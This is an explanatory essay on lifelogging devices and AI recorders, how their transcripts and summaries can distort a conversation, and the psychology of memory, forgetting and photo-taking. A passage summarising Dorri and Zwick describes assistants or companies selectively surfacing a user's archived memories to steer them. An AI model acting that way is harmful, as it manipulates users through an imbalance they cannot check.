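# Lifelogging and human memory: what a complete machine record does to recollection and to disputes about the past

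## Lifelogging devices and how human memory works

Lifelogging is the continuous, automatic recording of one's own daily life by camera, microphone or software. It began as a research practice among computer scientists. Several large companies now sell it to the public as AI recorders, which are wearables or apps that record daily life and use AI to summarise it and answer questions about it. A person's machine record is everything a device has stored about their past, including images, audio, transcripts and AI summaries.

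People who keep diaries or photo albums choose what to preserve, whereas a lifelogger leaves that choice to a timer, a sensor or a program. The resulting record may change what the owner remembers, and what happens when two people disagree about the past and one of them can look it up. Both effects depend on what the devices keep and on how people remember without them.

### From the memex to SenseCam

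Histories of lifelogging usually start with "As We May Think", a 1945 essay by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the Second World War. Bush imagined the memex, a desk, never built, in which a person would keep all their books, records and letters on microfilm and call up any of them. The owner could also link one item to another and save the link, then follow the same chain of associations years later. The essay also describes a walnut-sized camera worn on the forehead.

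From the late 1990s Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, tried to live with something close to the Memex. He scanned decades of letters, photographs, memos and books, and with Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder developed MyLifeBits, a database meant to hold all of it and, later, web pages and phone calls. Their first paper on the system, published in 2002, was subtitled "Fulfilling the Memex Vision". Most of what went into MyLifeBits already existed as documents, and recording the parts of a day that leave no document required a sensor worn on the body.

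Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, built a lifelogging device called SenseCam in 2003. In *SenseCam*, Hodges, Berry and Wood trace it to the idea of a "human black box recorder", like the ones in aeroplanes. The device was a small camera worn on a cord round the neck, with a fisheye lens that captured nearly everything in front of the wearer. It took a still picture every 30 seconds, and an extra one when the light changed sharply, when the camera was at rest and its infrared sensor detected someone passing, or when the wearer pressed a button. Another button stopped the pictures for about four minutes. SenseCam also logged light, temperature, movement and what triggered each picture, but it did not record sound.

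The wearer later played the pictures back on a computer like a flip-book, at up to twelve a second. At one picture every 30 seconds, a twelve-hour day produced 1,440 pictures, which took as little as two minutes to play.

The black box became a memory aid almost by accident, after the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur saw a prototype in late 2003 and thought of patients with severe memory loss. The first patient's results were striking enough that Microsoft made about 300 of the cameras for researchers and clinicians, and a commercial version followed in 2010. Gurrin, Smeaton and Doherty reviewed the field a few years later and attributed its growth to cheap storage and better sensors. They focused mainly on cameras because most of the research had, which leaves a gap, since the wearables that companies now promote most heavily record speech and convert it to text.

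### What companies sell in late 2026

Amazon bought Bee, a start-up that made a listening wristband, in 2025, and relaunched the brand on 15 October 2026. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, describes two devices: the Bee Frontier, a band for the wrist or the clothes at $74.99, and the Bee Eclipse, which clips magnetically to the back of a phone and was due to follow at $99.99. CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026) quotes the company's pitch that Bee notes "the details you might otherwise forget". Amazon had earlier described Bee on its own site as a mirror that draws on months of conversations, emails and health data, and can show the gap between how people think they spend their time and how they actually spend it. By that description, Bee corrects its owner's memory as well as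 adding to it.

Meta took another route into the same market by buying Limitless, the maker of a recording pendant. Siroker (2025), in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, told customers that sales had ended on 5 December 2025 and that support would continue through 2026. The service stopped that same day in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, China, Israel, South Korea and Turkey, where users had two weeks to download their transcripts before the company permanently deleted them. News of Meta's own device, the $299 Muse Charm, came on 2 December 2026. It has cameras and voice controls, according to Sunil (2026) in *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push*. Meta sells it as an AI agent and notetaker for the pocket.

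The Looki L1, a wearable camera on sale since August 2025, is the closest descendant of SenseCam. Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026) collected 5,053 social media comments about it for *Black Mirror?*, and some of the English-language commenters hoped the camera would help them win arguments.

Lifelogging may reach the most people through the Apple Watch. Apple (2026) announced in September that its new models would help users "remember key moments from their conversations". Siri Recap takes notes on conversations through the day, and Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) reported that both arrived in a test version for developers on 3 November, when Apple had given no date for a public release. *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still listed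 both as upcoming on 22 November. Apple will not offer them to under-18s or in China, nor at first in the European Union.

The functions below are those that Bee, Apple and Limitless describe on their own pages; for the Looki L1 they follow Ma and colleagues.

| Product | What it captures | What the owner can look up later |
|---|---|---|
| Bee | Conversations, between one press of a button and the next | Summaries, for 14 days on the free plan; transcripts and unlimited storage for $11.99 a month |
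| Siri Recap | Conversations, at times and places that the owner sets | Brief summaries; the owner can have them deleted automatically after up to seven days |
| Live Rewind | The last 15 seconds of speech, after a double press | A text snippet that vanishes about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the owner saves it |
| Looki L1 | Short clips, when the surroundings or the activity change | Daily summaries and a searchable archive that answers questions in plain language |
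| Limitless Pendant (existing customers only) | Conversations | Transcripts, which the owner can export |

All of these are so new that no known study has followed people for years with an AI that holds their whole record.

### From a conversation to an answer

Except for Live Rewind, these products work in much the same way. They take in sound or pictures and produce a sentence from them hours or months later. In an invented example of what can happen in between, Tom is wearing a recorder on Sunday 4 October when, during the washing-up, Anna sighs and says to him, "I suppose I could take the Friday off, if work calms down."

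A lifelogging device records only while it is on. Bee captures nothing until its owner presses the button, and Frontier owners can set the microphone to switch off after ten or fifteen minutes of silence. Siri Recap follows a schedule, favours the conversation most audible to the wearer, and pauses while the wearer listens to something through headphones. If Anna and Tom had already talked about the Friday that morning, while the device was charging, the record starts partway through their discussion and doesn't show that anything is missing. A microphone also doesn't capture Anna's facial expressions.

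Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text. This is where Anna's sigh goes, because a transcript has no place for it, and where a noisy tap can turn "can't" into "can". Bee and Apple delete the audio once they have processed it. The reason is a good one, privacy, since nobody can steal or subpoena a recording that does not exist. The price is that nobody can go back and listen to a doubtful word either. (Accounts of Bee conflict here. Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, a largely admiring column by an owner, mentions in passing that the device can make recordings too, while Amazon maintains that it never stores audio.)

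The next step is speaker labelling, which engineers call diarisation. Software groups stretches of speech by voice and, if it can, names each voice. GovTech Singapore's *Scribe FAQs*, which cover a note-taking tool for the country's public officers, warn that more speakers may make the tool less accurate about who said what, and that users may have to correct the summary by hand. A labelling mistake would attribute Anna's half-offer to Tom. Apple's Siri Recap avoids that error by skipping the step. It does not even separate "Speaker A" from "Speaker B", though names said aloud can appear in the notes. Tom's watch might then show "Discussed taking Friday off" without recording whose day off it was.

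Summarising is the step that removes the most. In Apple's version, the iPhone first condenses the transcript to less than half its length, cutting filler words, repetitions, "non-essential language" and anything that suggests the conversation's tone. It then sends the condensed text to Apple's servers, where a larger model writes the summary. The system is also designed to leave out some sensitive information, such as financial data. In Anna's sentence, "I suppose" is close to filler, and "if work calms down" could pass for a detail. Without them, the sentence becomes "Anna will take Friday off." Apple warns that important details may be "omitted, misunderstood, or summarized incorrectly" and advises users to check with the people involved when accuracy matters.

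The software has to store the text in a way that makes it searchable. A typical system records the date and time, splits the text into passages, and converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A split in the wrong place can separate an offer from its condition. Files also expire, and on Bee's free plan Tom's summary would be gone by 18 October.

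Suppose Tom pays for storage and asks in December, "Did Anna promise to take that Friday off?" The software converts the question into numbers too and fetches the handful of passages whose numbers are closest, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A week after the washing-up, Anna may have said "the Lisbon thing is off, sorry". Those words resemble the question much less, so the search may not return that passage. An empty result is worse, because Tom can't tell whether the conversation never took place, the recorder was off, the file had expired or the search missed it.

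Finally, a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations, receives the question and the fetched passages and writes a reply. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation, and Ma and colleagues describe its use in the Looki L1. The model can introduce errors by blending two conversations into one or filling a gap with something plausible. Tom can get a false answer even if the model does neither. The reply "Yes. On 4 October Anna said she would take Friday off" is faithful to the summary, even though Anna never said it.

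Tom's answer comes at the end of a chain of steps, and in most current products no one can trace it back to the start. Bee's free plan gives summaries without transcripts, and the paid plan adds transcripts, but Amazon doesn't offer the audio to anyone. Apple gives its users neither audio nor a transcript, and compares Siri Recap to notes that someone might jot down after a conversation. The missing information is provenance, meaning whether a statement about the past comes from a recording, a transcript, an AI summary, an inference or someone's recollection. Tom's answer is several steps removed from a recording, so anyone who treats it as one is wrong about its provenance.

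### Encoding, storage and retrieval

Psychologists describe human memory in terms much like the engineers', partly because they borrowed them from computing in the mid-twentieth century. Encoding is forming a memory during an event. Storage is keeping it afterwards, through changes in the brain that settle over hours and years. Retrieval is bringing it back. Human memory is least like a recorder at encoding. People take in what they attend to and what makes sense to them, so Tom, who badly wanted that Friday, may have encoded the offer and hardly noticed the "if".

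Autobiographical memory, a person's memory of the events of their own life, takes two forms that feel different. Someone may know that they went to a cousin's wedding, as they know the capital of France. Or they may recollect the wedding itself, including the rain on the tent, the speech that went on too long and what they felt about it. Endel Tulving, the Canadian psychologist who did most to establish this distinction, tested it in 1985 by asking people to mark each item they recognised as one they "remembered" or one they merely "knew". The distinction is basic to lifelogging because a device's answer, such as "You had lunch with Priya on 3 March", can let someone know that the lunch happened without helping them recollect any of it.

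Whether a person remembers something depends largely on the retrieval cue, the photo, phrase or smell that prompts the memory. Tulving and Donald Thomson argued in 1973 that a cue works to the extent that it matches what the person took in at the time. Hodges and colleagues suggest that this is why SenseCam's pictures work. Hundreds of images taken from the wearer's viewpoint probably include at least one from a moment when a memory was forming, and that image often looks trivial. The researchers say this is a guess and that they do not know why the pictures are such strong cues.

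The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar tested different kinds of memory cue on himself. For six years he wrote down one or two events a day, about 2,400 in all, noting what happened, who was there, where and when. He then tried to recall each event from one of these cues at a time. *My Memory* (1986) reports that what had happened was the best single cue and that the date alone was almost useless. The study covers only one man's memory, but it is a warning to designers, because the date is the one label that every machine record carries.

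People also have to work out where a memory came from. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued in *Source Monitoring* (1993) that people do this mostly quickly and without noticing, based on how vivid and detailed the memory is and how well it fits their other beliefs. They can therefore mistake vivid, plausible content from a friend's story or an old photograph for their own experience, an error psychologists call source confusion. They could make the same error with an AI summary they read last month.

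### Remembering as rebuilding

Much of this rests on the view that memory is reconstructive, meaning that people rebuild an event from fragments, general knowledge and later information rather than replaying it. The classic statement of this view is *Remembering* (1932), by the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett gave English readers a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", in which a young man joins a war party in canoes, receives a wound he cannot feel, learns that his companions are ghosts and dies at sunrise. The readers wrote the story down from memory fifteen minutes later, and again after weeks, months or in one case more than six years. Their versions became shorter and more like an English story. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and readers often left out the ghosts or added an explanation for them. Bartlett concluded that readers had kept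 an overall impression and a few details, and had filled in the rest from their own knowledge of how stories usually go.

Bartlett's experiment was loose by modern standards. He reported examples more than counts, and Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson showed in 1967 that readers told to be strictly accurate invented much less. But Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated the procedure under tighter control in 1999 and still found that distortion grew over six months. In the washing-up example, Tom's memory and his recorder's account are both reconstructions. Like memory, software that condenses a transcript to its "core meaning" keeps a gist and drops what seems inessential, and the language model at the end fills in from a general stock of likely sentences.

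Bartlett's readers changed a story without any outside influence. Elizabeth Loftus, an American psychologist, showed that outside information can also easily change what people remember. In the best-known of the experiments, which Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published in 1978, 195 students watched thirty colour slides of a red Datsun that turns at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian. Half of them saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. They then answered twenty questions, one of which mentioned a sign in passing, as in "Did another car pass the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign?" The sign mentioned was the right one for some students and the wrong one for others. Twenty minutes later, the students were shown both slides and asked which one they had seen. Of those who had read the right sign, 75 per cent chose correctly, compared with 41 per cent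 of those who had read the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the misleading question had drawn people towards a picture they had never been shown.

The students had watched a stranger's accident on slides and had no reason to doubt the questionnaire, so their case is quite different from Tom's memory of a conversation in his own kitchen. Researchers also dispute what happened to the students' memories. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out in 1985 that some students may never have noticed the sign, and that others may have remembered it well but trusted the experimenter more. They ran a test that removed the suggested answer. People who had seen a hammer and then read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench, and they did about as well as people who had read nothing misleading. On this interpretation, the false text left the original memory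 mostly intact and changed only what people reported.

The difference may hardly matter to Anna, since Tom now repeats the summary either way, but it matters a good deal for whether his memory can be corrected. If the original memory survives, a better cue might still bring it back, and the best cue for that Sunday would probably be the sound of Anna's voice, including her sigh.

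## Arguments for complete records and arguments for forgetting

Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell's 2009 book *Total Recall* argues for keeping a record of everything. Bell had by then spent about a decade filling MyLifeBits, a digital archive of his own life. *Delete*, published the same year by the information policy scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, makes the opposite case. Neither book had much data on how a record affects its owner, but both rest on claims about memory that researchers can test.

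### The case for keeping everything

Gemmell and Bell predicted in *Total Recall* that complete records would improve health, learning and productivity, and leave one's descendants a fuller story. Their examples from their own lives were more modest. In Knies's interview for Microsoft's research blog, *Total Recall: How to Have It All*, Bell recalled bringing the critical information with him to a hospital that did not know him. He had also settled a query about an expense claim with a photograph of a receipt he had thrown away. When Gemmell's son asked for an essay he had written years before, Gemmell found and e-mailed it within about a minute.

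The argument behind these stories is that it makes sense to keep every essay and receipt, because storing them costs almost nothing and nobody can tell in advance which ones they will need. This works only if the records are also easy to find. After his first paper on storing everything, in 2001, Bell decided that the main difficulty was search. Gemmell expected software to take over the labelling and summarising. By 2026 it largely has, though it makes the kinds of error that arose between Anna's sentence and Tom's answer.

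The book also makes a much bolder claim about accuracy. The information scholar Blanchette, who reviewed *Total Recall* and *Delete* together, quotes Bell's description of digital memory as "objective, dispassionate, prosaic, and unforgivingly accurate". Bell compares a life record to testimony in court, where people ask for the whole truth. Blanchette jokes that the "killer app" will be settling marital disputes, but he seriously objects that every archive leaves things out. A camera has one viewpoint, files decay or become unreadable, and people choose what goes in. Bell himself aimed to keep what he had read, not everything that others sent him.

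Bell was also more cautious about cameras than his reputation suggests. He told Knies that SenseCam had caught the public's imagination, but that he and Gemmell did not really advocate recording everything one sees. Most of his successes involved documents, and a scan of a receipt is nearly as good as the receipt, whereas an AI summary is a much poorer substitute for a conversation. Bell's decade with MyLifeBits is therefore good evidence for keeping papers but weak evidence for wearing a microphone. The case for the microphone would need evidence that recording conversations makes people's accounts of the past more accurate or their quarrels shorter.

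According to Microsoft (2009), Bell was convinced that the frailty of biological memory would soon be a thing of the past. A recorder adds a second account of events but leaves biological memory as frail as before. Experiments can test whether the recording improves, replaces or distorts what people remember.

### Recording with deletion built in

Some legal scholars take the fears about constant recording seriously but argue that good design can remove most of them. Their model is the police body camera, which films continuously but saves footage only when the officer presses a button, along with the thirty seconds before the press. A wearable could similarly delete everything after a week except the moments its owner marks. The owner would keep the car accident and the child's first steps, while a friend's tactless joke would disappear, as it does without a recording. These scholars think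 the law should punish harmful disclosure but not recording itself. They expect good manners to prevent much of the remaining harm once people get used to the devices and stop performing for them.

Some products available in 2026 delete data by default, including Apple's Live Rewind and Bee's free plan. But Bee also sells unlimited storage, so it earns more from customers who keep more.

The harder problem is that the owner alone decides what to save. If Tom has a week to choose, he can wait to see how a quarrel develops and keep the ten minutes that favour him. Deletion by default would then leave Anna facing a smaller and more slanted archive than a complete record. The scheme's defenders would be right if most owners left the defaults alone and the people around them talked as freely after six months as before, both of which can be measured.

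### Otto's notebook

Bell treated the machine record as a tool. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a record of the right kind would be part of its owner's mind. They imagine two New Yorkers who hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

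Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. In Gertler's reconstruction, the argument's first premise is that the notes play the same role in explaining Otto's behaviour as stored memories play in explaining other people's. Objecting that the notes are outside his skull doesn't answer the argument, because the dispute is about whether that matters.

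A common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and points out that we could also say Inga believes that her memory holds the address and then consults it, but nobody does because the extra step explains nothing.

Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make the case of Otto's notebook convincing. Many other external stores fall short of it, and an AI recorder meets some of the four criteria better than others.

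The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. But Tom turns to his recorder when he is in doubt or in an argument, and it is switched off for part of each day. A more devoted owner might meet the condition of constant use.

The information must also be available without difficulty. Clark and Chalmers allow short gaps, such as when Otto showers without his notebook or Inga sleeps. Tom can get an answer in seconds on most days, but his search may miss the passage he needs, and a company can withdraw the whole store, as Limitless did in Europe. *Rethinking Human-AI Interactions through the Maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes maintainability as a further criterion for trusting AI in this role, and the Limitless case suggests why such a criterion might be useful.

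Third, Otto automatically endorses what he reads. Clark thought that Google on a phone failed this test, because people treat search results with some suspicion. Users may trust an AI recorder more, since it answers in a fluent sentence about their own lives, with a date attached. But a user who follows Apple's advice and checks with the people involved keeps the recorder outside his mind, because it becomes part of his memory only once he stops checking.

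The fourth feature is that Otto consciously accepted each entry at some point, which is why it is in the notebook. Tom's recorder lacks this feature. Software wrote "Anna will take Friday off", and Tom may never have seen the sentence before December. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this feature is necessary. If it isn't, and Tom trusts the recorder enough, then he has believed since 4 October that Anna would take the Friday off, even if his own memory still included her "if". Few people would say that of him, which is a good reason to require the fourth feature.

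Even a store that meets all four conditions, and so counts as part of a person's memory on Clark and Chalmers's thesis, can be wrong. They describe a Twin Otto who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. He walks there, and they say he believes the museum is there. Their thesis also makes tampering more serious, because interfering with someone's notebook may be morally like interfering with the person. If so, a company that rewrote Tom's summaries without telling him would be doing something closer to altering his memory than to updating an app.

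Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that human memory follows regularities that notebooks lack, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list. Clark replies that one science can cover different mechanisms that do similar work, and in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) he still holds that building hybrid systems of people and tools is basic to human nature. Whoever is right, the difference between memory and record matters in a quarrel, because Anna can correct Tom's memory by talking to him, but the summary stays the same until someone edits it.

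An address is also an easier case than an experience, which Clark and Chalmers allow may depend only on the brain. Their argument therefore applies more clearly to knowing that a lunch took place than to recollecting it. Heersmink extends the idea to lifelogging and autobiographical memory, arguing that people who depend heavily on an object reconstruct an event by combining what it holds with what is in their heads. Researchers can measure that dependence by taking the object away and testing what the person still remembers, roughly as experiments on cognitive offloading do.

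### The case for letting things go

Mayer-Schönberger argued in *Useful Void* (2007), the paper that preceded *Delete*, that forgetting was the default for most of history because remembering took effort, ink or money. Digital storage reversed this, and deciding what to delete now takes more trouble than keeping everything.

Mayer-Schönberger sees two dangers. One concerns power, because people who know that their words will last may stop speaking freely. In *Teaching Computers How to Forget*, Schneier says this threatens to make everyone a politician. *Delete* opens with Stacy Snyder, a trainee teacher who lost her chance of a teaching certificate after posting a photo of herself captioned "Drunken Pirate". Her supervisors had already criticised her professionalism and her command of her subject, which weakens the example.

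Mayer-Schönberger also argues that forgetting lets people generalise and act in the present, and that a detailed past always within reach makes both harder. In his example, Jane is looking forward to seeing an old friend until a search of her e-mail turns up a quarrel she had forgotten. Her anger returns, although the friendship had long since recovered. He proposes requiring users to choose an expiry date whenever they save a file, mainly so that they stop and think about how long to keep it.

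Jane's story is the part of *Delete* most relevant to Tom and Anna, and it is a guess about psychology. Couples who replay old quarrels might become angry again, or might find that the quarrel was milder than they remembered. If they mostly calm down, the argument from time is much weaker. That result would not affect the argument from power, which needs a separate test of whether people say less when someone in the room is wearing a recorder.

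Liam Bannon, a researcher in human–computer interaction, had reached a similar position in *Forgetting as a Feature, Not a Bug* (2006). He objected that engineers had borrowed the word "memory" for computer storage and then judged human memory by the standards of a disk, where any loss is a fault. Bannon thought that forgetting was useful in human life and that designers should consider tools to support it. In a reply that Blanchette reproduces, Bell agreed with Bannon that more data does not imply better decisions, but added that flawed human resources do not imply good decisions either. Both remarks are true, but they leave open which records improve which decisions.

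### How quickly a memory should fade

Bannon did not say how much forgetting is useful, but John Anderson and Lael Schooler, two psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, had already found a way to quantify the question. Their paper *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991) started from the idea that retrieving a memory takes effort, so a well-designed memory would keep ready whatever its owner is most likely to need. They estimated that likelihood from records of the outside world. For *New York Times* headlines, for example, they calculated the chance that a word would appear on a given day from the number of days since it had last appeared. They did the same for words that parents spoke to children and for the senders of e-mails.

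In all three, the chance fell steeply at first and then ever more slowly, along a curve known as a power function:

P = A × T^(−b)

P is the chance that someone will need the item today, T is the number of days since they last needed it, and A and b are constants that set the height and steepness of the curve. Human forgetting has much the same shape. The main alternative, an exponential function, P = A × e^(−bT), falls by the same proportion over equal periods of time.

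Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Tom will need the name of a restaurant one day after he last needed it. On a power curve with b equal to 0.5, the chance after T days is 0.2 divided by the square root of T. It falls to 10 per cent after 4 days, 2 per cent after 100 days and 1 per cent after 400. An exponential curve that also goes from 20 to 10 per cent between day 1 and day 4 halves every three days, and by day 100 it has fallen to about two in a hundred billion. On a power curve, then, old information becomes unlikely to matter but is seldom worthless.

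Anderson's wider theory says that a memory is worth retrieving when the chance of needing it, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the effort of looking. If the restaurant's name is worth 50 units to Tom and the effort of looking is 1, the threshold is 2 per cent, and his brain should stop retrieving the name after 100 days. If a machine can look with a hundredth of the effort, the threshold drops to 0.02 per cent, which the curve reaches after a million days, or about 2,700 years. The argument that makes human forgetting sensible therefore implies that a machine should delete almost nothing, and it supports Bell at least as much as Bannon. Tom still has to spend his own time reading whatever the machine finds, but that is a better reason to rank old material low in a search than to delete it.

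The theory fits autobiographical memory reasonably well. Rubin describes a 1974 experiment in which Herbert Crovitz and Harold Schiffman asked people for a personal memory in response to each of a set of common nouns. The number of memories from any hour of a person's life fell as a power function of the hours since. But a matching curve does not prove that forgetting evolved to fit the world, and a word's return to the headlines is a rough measure of needing a memory. Disputes are a particular problem for the theory because Tom almost never needs Anna's exact words, but when he does, a lot may depend on them. The companies that run AI recorders could test the theory on real lives by tracking how often owners look things up and how old those things are.

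### Cues and completeness

Arguments based on storage costs and forgetting curves treat a record as a stock of information. The human–computer interaction researchers Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker asked what people wanted that information for. Their *Beyond Total Capture* (2010) distinguishes five uses of memory, and a complete record helps with some much more than others.

A complete record is most useful for retrieving, or finding a particular document or fact, such as a receipt. Recollecting means mentally going back over an experience, perhaps to work out where one left the keys, and a picture helps with this only if it triggers the memory. People reminisce for pleasure, usually with others, and a dozen good photographs may serve them better than ten thousand automatic ones. Reflecting means looking for patterns, such as how often someone works late, which requires totals and trends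 over long periods. Remembering an intention, such as calling the dentist on Tuesday, depends on a prompt at the right moment, so a recording of the promise to call doesn't help if it comes up on Wednesday.

Sellen and Whittaker's central point is that a stored picture is a cue for a memory, not the memory itself. A picture is useful if it brings the event back, and adding more pictures does not make any one of them a better cue. Wagenaar's diary had already shown that some cues work better than others. A complete record can even make the right picture harder to find, since a SenseCam worn every day would produce more than half a million pictures in a year. Whittaker had found that parents trying to locate their own family photographs from more than a year earlier failed nearly 40 per cent of the time.

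AI search weakens this objection, since software can now look through half a million pictures for the owner. But the software then chooses the cue instead of the owner, and it picks whatever most resembles the question. The picture that brings back a memory may be a trivial one that resembles nothing Tom would think to ask about. To settle this, researchers would have to give the same people a few well-chosen cues for some weeks of their lives and the full searchable record for other weeks, then compare what they recollect. If people clearly recollected more with the full record, that would be strong evidence against Sellen and Whittaker's view.

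### When only one side remembers

Bell pictured people who owned their own records, and Mayer-Schönberger worried about institutions that held records on everyone. An AI recorder combines the two situations, because its owner wears it and a company usually runs it. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) call the risk memory power asymmetry, an imbalance of power that arises when one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine the history of a relationship much better than the other. That party can then choose which parts of the past to bring up and how to interpret them. This differs from ordinary secrecy because both parties were present for the events.

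Dorri and Zwick say that the holder's advantage grows with how long the memories last, how accurate and searchable they are, and how well they link up across different parts of life. They describe four ways this advantage turns into power. An assistant can choose which memories to bring up, for instance by reminding a user in January that they regretted last January's shopping. A company can control the account of what happened, for instance by answering a complaint with archived conversations when the customer has only a recollection. Users can become dependent, since changing provider means losing their history. And over the years the archive comes to show what a person fears and what tempts them.

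The paper is about companies and their customers, but its definition fits a household with one recorder in it. Tom remembers less of his past than Amazon's servers hold, and he can look up far more of Anna's words than she can. Anna is in the worst position of the three because she is in the archive but can't search it. Couples have always had some inequality of this kind. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him. But Nell was a participant with her own memory, and her husband could ask whether she was sure.

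Power in a dispute comes from being believed, so Dorri and Zwick's account, which lists accuracy among the sources of power, needs amending. Tom's summary is wrong, but it gives him an advantage until Anna can show the error. An experiment could separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of being believed by giving one member of a pair a record that is sometimes false and measuring how often the other concedes.

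The paper has no data, but it makes predictions. The most interesting is that users' well-being rises as an AI's memory increases from none to a moderate amount, with short retention and few links between areas of life, then falls as retention extends to years. Confirming this would require randomly assigning people to different retention periods and following them for a long time, which no known study has done.

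### People who remember almost every day

A few people already live with something like Bell's ideal. In 2006 Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described a Californian woman, later identified as Jill Price, who could say what she had done on almost any date since her early teens. When asked without warning for the dates of 24 Easters, she wrote them down with only one mistake, a date two days off, and added what she had been doing on each. Psychologists now call this highly superior autobiographical memory. Price described it as "non-stop, uncontrollable, and totally exhausting", and Mayer-Schönberger uses her case as a warning in *Delete*.

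Price may not be typical. The actress Marilu Henner, who has the same ability, speaks of it with pleasure. Aurora LePort and colleagues studied eleven such people in 2012 and found that many had obsessive tendencies, which might explain some of the distress or some of the memory. The eleven did no better than other people on most standard laboratory tests. In a later study, LePort's group asked people with and without the ability about their own past. The two groups recalled events from a week earlier about equally well, but a gap appeared for events a month old and was still large for events ten years old. People with superior memory seem to take in about as much as other people but forget it much more slowly.

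People with highly superior autobiographical memory still reconstruct the past when they remember it. In 2013, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 of them, along with 38 people of similar age and sex. Some tasks used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", to prompt people to remember "sleep", which was not on the list. In another, people watched a slide show and then read a misleading text about it, much as in Elizabeth Loftus's earlier experiments. In a third, the researchers mentioned footage of United Flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001, which does not exist. The people with superior memory remembered words that were not on the lists, and they were about as likely as the others to say that they had seen the footage. After the misleading text, they reported more false details than the comparison group did.

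With only 20 people, the size of that last difference is uncertain. The broader result counts against the hope that remembering more protects against remembering wrongly. It may not apply to machine records, because a misleading questionnaire might add false details to Jill Price's memory but would not change a stored file. Price also cannot switch off her memory the way Tom can switch off his recording. To settle whether the result applies, a study would need to compare people who regularly review an accurate record of their lives with people who do not, then expose both groups to the same false suggestion. If the reviewers resist it better, a machine record offers protection that even an extraordinary memory lacks.

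## Experiments on taking photos and saving information

The owner of an AI recorder will never look at most of what it stores. This already happens with phones. Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026), in *Digital amnesia*, cite an estimate that the average smartphone holds about 2,000 photos, and they think it likely that people never revisit most of them. So it matters how recording affects memory when nobody opens the record. If Tom took in less of Anna's sentence because his device was running, his memory of it was already weaker before he asked the device anything, and he has less to check its answer against.

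Psychologists have studied how saving information affects memory mostly with cameras, screenshots and computer files. In a typical experiment, people press a button to save some things and only look at others, then take a memory test without access to what they saved. An always-on recorder saves things without a button press for each one, so the cause of any effect matters as much as its size.

### Henkel's museum tour

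*Point-and-Shoot Memories* (Henkel, 2013) described the experiment that began this line of research. An experimenter led 27 students individually around a university art museum, after warning them that they would be asked what the works looked like. Each student spent 30 seconds at each of 30 objects, looking at half of them for the full time and at the other half for 20 seconds before photographing the whole object.

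The next day the students answered multiple-choice questions about details, such as what a Tang dynasty warrior held in his hands. They got 55 per cent right for objects they had photographed and 64 per cent for objects they had only looked at, where guessing would have given 25 per cent. They were also slightly less likely to recognise a photographed object as one from the tour (88 against 91 per cent). But when asked to list the objects they remembered, they listed 47 per cent of the photographed ones and 48 per cent of the others. Henkel used the term "photo-taking impairment" for poorer memory of things one has photographed than of things one has only looked at.

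The students had spent ten of their thirty seconds working a camera, which alone could explain the result. Henkel therefore gave 46 other students 25 seconds with each object before telling them whether to photograph it, so that taking a photo added to their time with the object. They still did worse on objects they photographed whole, getting 38 per cent of details right, against 44 per cent for objects they only looked at.

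For some objects in this experiment, the students had to zoom in on one part, such as the warrior's hands. Photographing these objects did not impair memory for detail. Students got 46 per cent of the questions right, and did about as well on parts outside the close-up as on the part inside it. Zooming in seems to make people attend to the whole object. They attended less to where it was, though. When asked which of four rooms an object had been in, students were right 74 per cent of the time for objects they had only looked at, 67 per cent for those they had photographed whole and 45 per cent for those they had photographed close up.

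### Photos that nobody will keep

An obvious explanation is cognitive offloading, which means relying on an outside store instead of one's own memory, as people do when they write down a phone number and stop repeating it. If Henkel's students left the warrior's details to the camera, taking photos should impair memory less when people know that the camera won't save them.

In *Forget in a Flash*, Soares and Storm (2018) tested how taking photos affects memory. They showed 42 students 15 paintings on a screen for 15 seconds each. The students only looked at five, photographed five with a phone's ordinary camera, and photographed five with Snapchat, an app whose photos disappear after the user sends them. After ten minutes of Tetris, they answered questions about the paintings' details. Compared with the paintings they had only looked at, they did worse by 0.70 standard deviations on those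 photographed with the ordinary camera and by 1.21 on those photographed with Snapchat. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and researchers conventionally call a gap of 0.5 medium.

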